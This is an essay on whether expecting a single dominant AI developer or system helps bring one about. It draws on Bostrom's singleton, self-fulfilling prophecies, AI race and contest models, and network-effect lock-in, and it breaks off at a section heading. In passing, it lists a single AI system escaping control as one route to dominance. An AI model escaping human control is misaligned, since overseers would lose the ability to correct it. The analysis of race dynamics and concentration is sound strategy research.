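# Whether AI strategies built around a single winner help to create one

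## The expectation of a single winner and how it could bring itself about

People disagree about how the competition to build advanced AI will end. One developer, state or AI system could end up in charge, or several independent actors could hold advanced systems in a lasting balance, with none able to dominate the rest. Writers on AI strategy call the second a multipolar outcome. Anyone who expects a single winner has a reason to pick the likely one early and to fund it, work for it or plan for its victory. But those choices may alarm rivals, speed up development and draw capital and staff towards a few firms, and so help to produce the single winner that people expected.

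The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this outcome its usual name, a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition is wide enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart, or even a moral code that spread to everybody and that its followers enforced on one another. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal state does.

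A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that would let somebody create a singleton by force or threat. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, takes the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a superiority in technology and other resources so great that its holder could achieve "complete world domination". Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), makes clear that having the advantage and using it are separate steps. The United States did not attempt world domination just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, but readers of the guide argued over whether it held such an advantage. One thought that quick strikes on Soviet cities could have brought world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

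The case that a singleton is inevitable has two parts. First, Bostrom points to a long trend towards larger units of human organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues far enough, it ends with a single unit. Second, an agency that made the breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up. Surveillance and other security technologies might then keep the resulting singleton stable forever. Permanence strengthens the argument, because if the world can become a singleton but never stop being one, the chance that it has become one grows over time.

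Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he notes that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds harder to form. His hypothesis doesn't specify when a singleton will form or who will form it, so a treaty organisation that grew into a world republic over three centuries would confirm it. The further claim that one of today's AI developers will probably become the singleton therefore gets no support from the historical trend and relies only on the argument about a runaway lead.

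In 2014, Grace wrote that few people believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future. That view has since become more common, at least among those who expect powerful AI soon. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that opposes this trend, observes that most plausible scenarios with short timelines lean heavily towards one centre of power: AI companies work closely with a government, the government nationalises them, or a single AI system escapes control.

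### From the expectation to the advice

Someone who expects a runaway lead can reason that one developer will win whatever anybody does, and that its values, or those of the AI it builds, will shape everything afterwards. They can then conclude that it is most useful to identify the likely winner, help the most careful candidate win, and influence it from close by. People can act on this by funding a lab, working there, or supporting plans for one lab or country to build a decisive lead.

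The plans are the most publicly visible of these. Mateusz dates their prominence to 2024, and particularly to two essays. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" for the United States. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead, with "robust military superiority" as one source of leverage. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

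The problem with this reasoning is that it assumes there will be a winner and leaves open only who it will be. Money and talent that can change who wins can probably also change how fast the contest runs and how many serious contenders it has.

### Prophecies that make themselves true or false

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of how an expectation can cause the thing expected. He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that is falsely rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the lengthening queue frightens others into joining it. Because the bank cannot turn all its assets into cash at once, each withdrawal brings it closer to insolvency, and by the end of the second day it is ruined.

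A self-fulfilling prophecy, on Merton's definition, begins as a false belief about a situation. The belief leads people to act differently, and their actions make it true. The prophet can then cite events as proof of having been right from the start. Another of Merton's examples is closer to the case of AI. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring it about.

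People can also respond to a prediction in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, though "self-defeating prophecy" is now the more common name. For example, a warning of heavy traffic can send enough drivers onto other roads to leave the main one clear. Bostrom allowed for something similar with singletons when he wrote that "enlightened resistance" might lower the chance of one forming, if the costs and risks of creating it outweighed the benefits.

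Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gave Merton's idea a form that researchers can test. X believes that Y is *p*, X therefore does *b*, and because X does *b*, Y becomes *p*. For example, a teacher believes a pupil is gifted and so teaches her better, and as a result she does well. An observer could see the same belief and the same result if the pupil really was gifted and the teacher had simply judged her correctly. The test is counterfactual. If the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, the pupil would have got a mediocre result if the prophecy was self-fulfilling, but would have done well anyway if the judgement was simply correct.

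Biggs adds a condition that Merton left implicit. At least some of the people involved must misread the sequence of events and take the outcome for a fact that was there all along. He uses this condition to exclude conventions such as driving on the left, which British drivers follow knowing that they do so because other drivers do. Advocates of an American push for a decisive lead in AI could be misreading events in this way. Mateusz reports that they commonly claim China would race anyway. If they are wrong, an American race causes the Chinese racing that they cite to justify it, rather than responding to it.

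### The causal chain, link by link

A strategy built around a single winner helps to create one only if the belief leads to an act, rivals react to it, their reaction speeds up the race, the faster race increases concentration, and that concentration produces a singleton. Any of these steps can fail even if the ones before it occur.

Expecting a single winner does not help to create one if people would have acted the same way for other reasons. Investors who expect a good return will fund a promising lab whether or not they think it will rule the world, and Mateusz says the promise of great profits is a major motive behind the growth of AI research.

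Rivals must also notice the act and take it as a threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this could happen between states. They argue that the prospect that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world risks setting off intense competition, and that a story that the race is already on has taken hold in the United States. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they find that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to get to superintelligence first. They add that the repeated loosening of American export controls on advanced chips suggests that the United States has not raced consistently either. They fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story spreads. This resembles an early stage of Merton's inevitable war, but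 nobody has yet clearly observed the reaction they warn about.

Racing means developing faster, or with less caution, because of what rivals do or seem likely to do. Reacting to a rival turns into a race most easily when both sides are guessing at each other's intentions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, models the competition for artificial superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states would rather that everyone held back and race only if they believe that others will. The same states with the same interests can therefore end up in restraint or in a race, depending almost entirely on what they believe about each other. The model assumes informed, rational states and a technology that gives the first to build it a decisive military advantage, so it describes the logic of the situation better than it predicts what any actual government will do.

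The link from racing to concentration is much less certain. Concentration is the share of frontier capability, computing power, capital or revenue that the few largest developers hold. A race raises it when each round costs more than the last and smaller developers drop out. But fear of one lab can also lead people to found another, as the founders of OpenAI did partly in response to DeepMind. The new lab speeds up the race but also adds a competitor. A merger of two leading labs would probably ease the race but raise concentration.

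Bostrom (2017), in a paper on openness in AI development, shows how a more dangerous race can go together with a less likely singleton. Sharing algorithms narrows the gap between developers. Suppose that making a powerful system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. In a close race, a developer that stops to do that work loses the lead to another, perhaps less careful, developer, so every developer is under pressure not to stop. But the narrower gap also makes it less likely that any one developer gets far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lowers the probability of a singleton. Bostrom counts those as two separate effects, since a singleton could be an arrangement in which many people's wishes count. A person could consistently oppose a small group capturing the future and still want a singleton.

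On the usual view, speed turns concentration into a singleton. A draft paper on *the polarity problem* starts from the idea that one AI system will probably dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before a second such system appears, though the draft later calls this idea too imprecise. Racing speeds up the leader's gains, which makes a singleton more likely, but it also shortens the lag, which makes one less likely. In an invented example, a system's capability doubles every month and its nearest rival is six months behind, so the leader is 64 times as capable. If racing cuts the lag to two months, the ratio falls to four. But if racing also shortens the doubling time to ten days, the two-month lag again contains six doublings, and the ratio returns to 64. Knowing that a race has become faster or closer is therefore not enough to tell whether a singleton has become more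 likely.

A team's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on its size as well as its speed. In a contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the world before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same rough arithmetic, a team with a hundred times that budget would need a 100-fold jump. Concentrating capital in one team therefore reduces the jump it needs, but the jump is still very large.

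Even a large lead may not be decisive. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where overwhelming superiority did not produce the political results Washington wanted, and warns that a race for a decisive advantage could end in a nuclear-style stand-off with no winner. A race might also lead to a singleton that no lab's backers had in mind. Bostrom observed in 2005 that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could build support for a world authority.

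### Four tests for a particular case

If somebody backed a lab because they expected a single winner, and the lab later grew, that proves little, because the chain can break in so many places. Biggs's account and the distinction between racing and concentration suggest four questions to ask about any such case.

1. Was the belief the motive? Biggs doubts one of Merton's own examples on this ground. Merton held that white Americans denied Black Americans a proper education because they thought them intellectually inferior; Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear. The way to find out is to imagine changing the belief and nothing else. If a founder or funder would have gone ahead anyway, for profit or out of scientific ambition, the expectation of a single winner did not cause the act.

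2. Did the reaction follow the act? The rival has to have moved afterwards, and because of it. A competitor that was already hiring and buying chips for its own reasons was not reacting, however neatly the dates line up.

3. What would have happened otherwise? This is the hardest to answer. Experiments give the strongest proof that a belief has fulfilled itself, according to Biggs, but nobody can rerun the history of AI with one lab removed. The answer has to rest on what the people involved wrote at the time, and on whether somebody else stood ready to found, fund or staff a similar project.

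4. Did concentration rise? An act can pass the other three tests and fail here, if the reaction it provoked left more developers near the frontier than before. In that case the expectation sped up the race and made its own fulfilment less likely. A pass, on the other hand, shows only that fewer hands hold more of the field; no singleton exists, so whether concentration would go on to produce one remains a matter of argument.

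## Race models: what belief in a decisive prize does to effort and safety

The Tullock contest is a standard economic model of how hard rivals compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Each rival chooses how much effort to put in, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. For AI developers, effort would mean money, chips and researchers' time, and a lab that put in a quarter of the total would have a one in four chance of winning.

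Suppose that *n* identical rivals each believe the prize is worth *V*, and measure effort in the same units as the prize. A rival that puts in *e*, when all of them together put in *E*, wins with probability *e*/*E* and so expects to gain *Ve*/*E* − *e*. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (*E* − *e*)/*E*², so it gains by adding effort until *V*(*E* − *e*)/*E*² falls to 1. Identical rivals all stop at the same effort, so *E* = *ne*. Substituting this gives an effort of (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² for each rival and (*n* − 1)*V*/*n* in total. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no rival can do better by changing only its own effort.

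| Rivals | Effort of each (*V* = 100) | Total effort | Chance of winning | Expected profit of each | Total effort if *V* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33% | 11.1 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 25% | 6.3 | 150 |

A third rival spends 22.2 and the other two each cut back from 25 to 22.2, so total spending rises from 50 to 66.7. Someone who founds a third lab because they expect a single winner therefore gets a one in three chance of winning and raises total spending by a third. Existing rivals don't cut back in every type of contest. Peng (2006), in *On the Number of Contestants and Equilibrium Individual Effort*, shows that an entrant always lowers individual effort in Tullock contests but can have a different effect where the link between effort and outcome is noisier.

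If everyone doubles their estimate of the prize, everyone doubles their effort, whether or not the estimate is right. Two rivals who believe the prize is 200 spend 100 between them, so if it is really 100, their spending equals the whole prize. Three such rivals would spend 133 and on average lose money. Spending can grow faster than effort when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) works through a contest with many entrants in which costs rise with the square of effort, so doubling the prize doubles effort and quadruples spending.

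### When only some rivals believe

People disagree about whether AI will have one winner, so rivals may value the prize differently. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution for this case. If *p* rivals are active, each values the prize at its own *v*, and Γ is the sum of 1/*v* over them, then each spends (*p* − 1)/Γ × (1 − (*p* − 1)/(*v*Γ)).

If one of two rivals comes to believe the prize is worth 200 while the other still values it at 100, the believer puts in 44.4 units of effort and the sceptic 22.2. Total effort rises to 66.7, from 50 when both valued the prize at 100, but the sceptic's own effort falls slightly, from 25. In this model, the believer provokes a race only by persuading the sceptic that the prize is worth 200, in which case each puts in 50. If the model is roughly right, people who announce that the winner of AI will rule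 the world do more to speed up their rivals than people who quietly spend a lot of money on it.

In the same formula, belief can also reduce the number of competitors. If a second believer joins, so that two rivals value the prize at 200 and the sceptic values it at 100, the sceptic's best effort is zero. In general, two believers drive out anyone who values the prize at half as much as they do or less. The field shrinks because people who don't expect a decisive prize see no point in competing with those who do. But it can't shrink to one, since a Tullock contest always has at least two active contestants.

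Effort also depends on how sharply the contest rewards a small lead. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoffs for contests in which effort counts more than proportionally. If the chance of winning depends on the square of effort, two rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend 50 each and keep nothing. Spending also depends on whether rivals can see what the others spend. Three rivals who choose at the same time spend 66.7 in total. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), they spend 78.9 if they choose one after another and each sees what the earlier ones spent. That is more than four rivals spend when they choose at the same time.

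### Getting ahead by taking fewer precautions

Tullock's contestants choose only how much to spend. AI developers can also get ahead by skipping safety work, and *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. The model has influenced most later work on AI races.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then builds its AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's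 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, *s*, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore lower safety, while a larger μ, which means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking, raises it.

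Teams that know only their own capability behave differently, because the weak ones gamble and the strong ones can afford to be careful. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is a dangerous one. With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
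|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row here, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

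The table also separates the belief that one team will win from the belief that everyone else will then lose everything. Every version of this model has a single winner, so the first belief can't explain why one row is more dangerous than another. The second does, because it amounts to high enmity, meaning that a team thinks it would be very bad for somebody else to win. A team that expected a singleton but thought any careful winner would treat everyone well would have an enmity near 0 and no reason to cut corners.

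To lower the risk, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, though a merger would also raise concentration.

### How decisive the race is

In *Racing to the precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. In real research, luck sometimes lets a weaker team win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, with two states as the competitors. A parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and 73% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, and the model reduces to the older one.

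More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If cutting corners barely improves the odds of winning, nobody wants to run the extra risk, but if a little extra performance decides the race, the temptation is strong. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. A state that learns how capable its rival is may feel less pressure if the two are far apart, or drop its precautions if they are close. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when the decisiveness parameter *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. This qualifies the older result that information makes races more dangerous.

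They also distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be rivals, or the technology may matter so much that losing is unbearable whoever wins. Two hostile states racing to build a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to skimp on safety, since the loser ends up only slightly worse off. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage raises enmity in the second way, even between states with no prior hostility. Anyone who thinks a small lead will be decisive has also raised their estimate of *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may add risk if it is unfounded.

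Their historical cases are suggestive but don't test the model. In one, the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would see itself as hopelessly behind and give way. The United States hurried to build its own instead. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. So a false claim of a lead set off a race that hurt the side that made the claim. But the American stock passed 1,000 by 1965, and nearly all of that growth came after the Americans knew they were ahead, so the mistaken belief can't explain it.

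The atomic bomb raises a similar difficulty. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in perceived decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the same behaviour. The evidence of motive is better for Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

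*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which closing the gap can raise or lower the danger. Knowledge grows over time, so a state can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands it better. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is too weak to have much hope, that state holds back, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it gambles, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Giving a favoured lab or country a longer lead could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the lead is long enough to make the others give up.

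### Whether a pause can hold

These models let competitors choose how careful to be. Two more recent ones ask whether states would choose to hold back at all.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models the race as two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added danger of catastrophe.

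When the other side holds back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is also stable, but the difficulty is that each side has to trust the other to choose it. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race in much the same way.

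Some invented numbers show how much restraint depends on belief. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 25. The gain from breaking ranks is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is less than *c*, so restraint can hold. Now suppose both governments come to believe that the winner takes everything and that winning is worth twice as much, so *A* is 200 and *B* is 0. The gain rises to 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is more than *c*, and restraint no longer holds, even though the technology is as dangerous as before.

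In a longer version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, earning returns on ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, which happens with probability *p* in each round. Restraint holds if the careful pace earns enough more than the fast one before then to offset the temptation to rush, which is 40 − 25 = 15 in the example. The extra return needed per round is 15 × *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 1.7 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and 15 if the chance is 50%. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, even if beliefs about the prize stay the same. The condition may be hard to meet in any case, because a faster developer would often expect to earn *more* in the meantime. Both countries earn more when both hold back than when both rush, but this helps sustain restraint only if they can see each other's choices and respond to a breach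 by accelerating permanently.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a full moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states pauses, with no risk of catastrophe if it eventually wins, or races, with a 15% risk if it wins. The cost of losing control of the AI, *C*, can be greater than the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For evenly matched states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

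| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pausing is best if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least | Pausing is best even if the rival races, when *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. In between, either outcome is stable, and the states need to trust each other to reach the better one. A smaller advantage for the winner and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier to sustain. Confidence that superintelligence is within reach and confidence that its first owner will dominate therefore each make a pause harder to sustain.

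A lead can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose *C* is 2, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. Evenly matched states can then settle on a mutual pause. If one state instead has a lead of 0.2, enough for an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, it prefers to pause whatever the other does. But the state behind prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% in an all-out race and zero when two equal states pause. Some advocates of a decisive lead want the leader to be able to be cautious. The leader in this example can be, but its pause gives the other state a reason to race.

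The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. The 15% figure comes from the paper's interpretation of expert surveys, and a different figure would change the thresholds.

The two models differ on whether one side's restraint helps when the other side races. In the RAND model, the danger is the same once either country accelerates, so a country that holds back alone lowers its own odds of winning without making anyone safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a careful state lowers the risk whenever it wins, and may rationally pause alone. Which assumption fits better probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. The RAND assumption fits a war that starts because one side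 is racing, while Roussel and colleagues' assumption fits an accident inside the winning project.

### What the models cannot show

All of these models fix the prize in advance. *V*, *A* and *W* are numbers that the players know, and nothing the players do makes dominance more or less attainable. The models can therefore show what follows if people believe in a decisive prize, but not that such a prize exists. They leave out increasing returns, through which early spending could enlarge the leader's advantage. They also leave out a plausible way for the belief to spread, in which one lab sees another's enormous budget and concludes that the prize must be enormous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an extension in which each state has its own view of how decisive the race is. A state that thought its rival believed in a decisive race might then cut corners on safety even if it didn't believe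 in one itself. Abraham and colleagues also leave differing perceptions to future work.

The models also assume that players are rational and calculate correctly. Overconfidence, a common mistake, can lower or raise effort depending on the number of rivals. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) considers rivals who overrate what their own effort achieves. If each counts its own effort double in a simple contest for 100, two rivals spend 22.2 each, less than the 25 that realistic ones would spend, because both think they are comfortably ahead. Four overconfident rivals spend 24 each instead of 18.8, because a crowded field looks more winnable to all of them. Whether people under pressure behave like either kind of player is a matter for experiments.

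The models also take the list of competitors as given. No investor decides whether to fund a new lab, no employee leaves to found one, and budgets in the safety models stay fixed. Most of the games end when somebody wins, so they assume a single winner. Roussel and colleagues point out that a real loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. Two competitors would then hold the technology, and the first one's caution would no longer determine how much danger everyone faced.

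## When expectations choose the winner: increasing returns and their limits

In some markets, unlike in the race models, a competitor becomes more likely to win because people expect it to. A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people are on the same network, so anyone choosing between two networks that don't connect has to guess which one others will join. If everybody guesses the same network, it can become the better buy even if its telephones are worse. This is a case of increasing returns, in which each gain in size or use makes the next gain easier.

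Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, worked out when such guesses can decide a market. In their model, buyers first guess how many customers each firm will have. The firms then choose how much to sell, taking those guesses as given. An outcome is an equilibrium only if every firm ends up with the number of customers that buyers expected. The same products and costs can have several of these fulfilled-expectations equilibria, including some where one firm sells everything and others where several firms share the market.

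An expected monopoly comes about only if the network effect is strong. Let *A* be the most that any buyer would pay, above the cost of production, for a product that nobody else used, and let *v*(*y*) be the value that a network of *y* customers adds. Each further sale requires a price cut of 1. If people expect a firm to have no customers, its profit margin per sale is therefore at most *A* minus the other firms' total sales, and it stays out of the market once those sales reach *A*. Katz and Shapiro prove that a sole seller sells that much only if *v*(*A*) is at least *A*.

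In an invented example, *A* is 100 and *v*(*y*) is 12 times the square root of *y*, so *v*(100) is 120. A sole seller sells 114 units, and an entrant can't sell profitably. But two firms selling 66 units each are also in equilibrium, so expectations determine whether the market has one seller or two. If the multiplier is 8, *v*(100) is 80. A sole seller would sell 87 units, but an entrant could charge up to 13 above cost, so the expectation of a monopoly would not come true.

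Nobody in this model has to be mistaken. Buyers could know that the winner wins only because they all expect it to, in which case Biggs would call the outcome a convention. It is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if they think the favourite would have won regardless of what they expected.

### An example with two labs

Suppose, for illustration, that every backer of AI labs values lab A at *b* times the share of all backing they expect A to get, and lab B at 1 plus *b* times B's expected share. The number *b* measures how much other people's support adds to a lab's value. Apart from this support, B is the better lab by 1.

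If *b* is 3 and everyone expects A to win all the backing, A is worth 3 and B only 1, so everyone backs A and the weaker lab wins. If everyone expects B to win instead, B is worth 4 and A nothing, so expectations alone decide the winner. If *b* is 0.5 and everyone expects A to win, A is worth only 0.5 and B is still worth 1, so backers prefer B and the prediction fails.

| *b* | Value of A if all expect it to win | Value of B in that case | Expected share above which people back A |
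|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None is high enough |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |

A minority who are certain that A will win can bring that about only if their belief spreads or they have enough money to carry A past two-thirds of the total by themselves. Suppose *b* is 3 and backers with a fifth of the money are certain that A will win, while the rest correctly expect A to get only that fifth. To the rest, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 3.4, so they back B, and B wins.

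So far there is a single winner whatever people expect, because all backers agree that B is the better lab. Suppose instead that half of them prefer A by 1 and half prefer B by 1. With *b* at 0.5, each half backs its favourite and the labs share the field, whatever people expect. With *b* at 3, the labs still share the field if people expect them to, but if everyone expects A to take everything, those who prefer B back A instead and A wins the whole field. In this version, the expectation of a single winner increases concentration as well as determining which lab wins.

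### Early luck and early money

A market can also tip without anyone predicting the winner. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes people adopting one of two technologies in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and each adoption makes the chosen technology better for later adopters. People take into account how many others have already adopted each technology, but they don't try to predict how many will.

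Suppose a natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1. Once technology A is 11 adopters ahead, everyone from then on chooses A, even people who naturally prefer B. If neither starts ahead, each technology wins half the time, and the contest lasts 121 adopters on average. If a sponsor gives A five adopters at the start, A's chance of winning rises to 73%. If B has already won and another hundred people have adopted it, the same five adopters make no difference. A funder who wants to influence the winner in such a market therefore has to act early, when it is hardest to know which candidate deserves support.

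In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concludes that an economy can get stuck with a less efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. Early luck can cause this lock-in, and rational expectations about what later adopters will choose, the mechanism Katz and Shapiro describe, can make it worse.

Silicon Valley had embraced the theory by the 1990s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company launched its programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

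The 1983 model leaves out much that matters for AI labs. Nobody owns or prices the technologies in it, but a lab that is falling behind can cut its prices, copy the leader or look for new investors. Some technologies also become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If returns diminish in this way, the technologies share the market and early luck has no lasting effect.

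### What could make a lead in AI grow

Expectations affect the outcome most directly through funding. An investor who thinks a lab will dominate may pay more for each share, so the lab can raise more without giving up more ownership. It can then buy more computing power and train a better model. But once everybody expects lab A to win, its shares may cost so much that the next investor would do better to buy shares in lab B, which weakens the effect.

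Computing power can preserve an advantage for a while, because a rival that raises the same sum later still has to obtain chips and build data centres. A shortage of chips may not narrow the gap between labs the way a shortage of dam sites limits hydroelectric power's advantage over other energy sources, because the labs compete for many of the same chips. When one lab's orders raise the price, its rivals pay more too, and the poorest may suffer most.

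Staff may prefer to work for the likely winner because of its computing power, the colleagues they would have and the prospects of its shares. User data helps a leader more slowly. People's requests reveal where a model fails, and fixing the failures attracts more people. But developers soon learn the common failures, so each extra million users probably adds less than the last. Katz and Shapiro likewise assume that the value each extra customer adds to a network shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

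AI that speeds up AI research could have the largest effect, since each improvement would bring the next one sooner. It extends the leader's lead only if the leader gets more of the speed-up than its rivals. A lab that sells its best model to everyone may speed up its competitors' research as well as its own.

### What could make it shrink

Imitation, published research and departing staff all pass some of a leader's gains to its rivals. In the example with two labs and *b* at 3, suppose lab B can copy half of whatever A gains from its backing. If everyone expects A to win, A is still worth 3 but B is now worth 2.5, so A wins narrowly. If B can copy more than two-thirds, B is worth more than 3 and wins even though everyone expected A to. A leader can therefore lose the advantage of being expected to win even if its own abilities don't decline.

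Customers who use several suppliers don't need to guess which one will win. Katz and Shapiro show that if all products are fully compatible, so that every customer benefits from the whole market's size, the only equilibrium is for the firms to share the market equally, and expectations don't determine a winner. Firms with large networks or good reputations therefore tend to resist compatibility, and small ones tend to want it. A large firm can veto a common standard, but it can't always stop a rival from building an adapter. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. An AI lab could similarly make its service accept software that customers had written for the leading service.

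Investors who back several labs also make the prophecy harder to fulfil. If half of all backing is always split equally between A and B, A can get at most 75% of the total, which is still above the 67% it needs when *b* is 3. If four-fifths is split this way, A can get at most 60%, so it can't become the better choice even if all the other backers are completely confident in it.

A dominant firm may want competitors. Katz and Shapiro find that a monopolist can earn less than it would with one rival, because buyers foresee high prices, expect a smaller network and will pay less for the product. In *Network externalities, complementarities, and invitations to enter*, Economides (1996) finds that a leading firm with exclusive technology can gain by inviting rivals into the market if the network effect is strong enough.

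### RAND's decisive economic advantage

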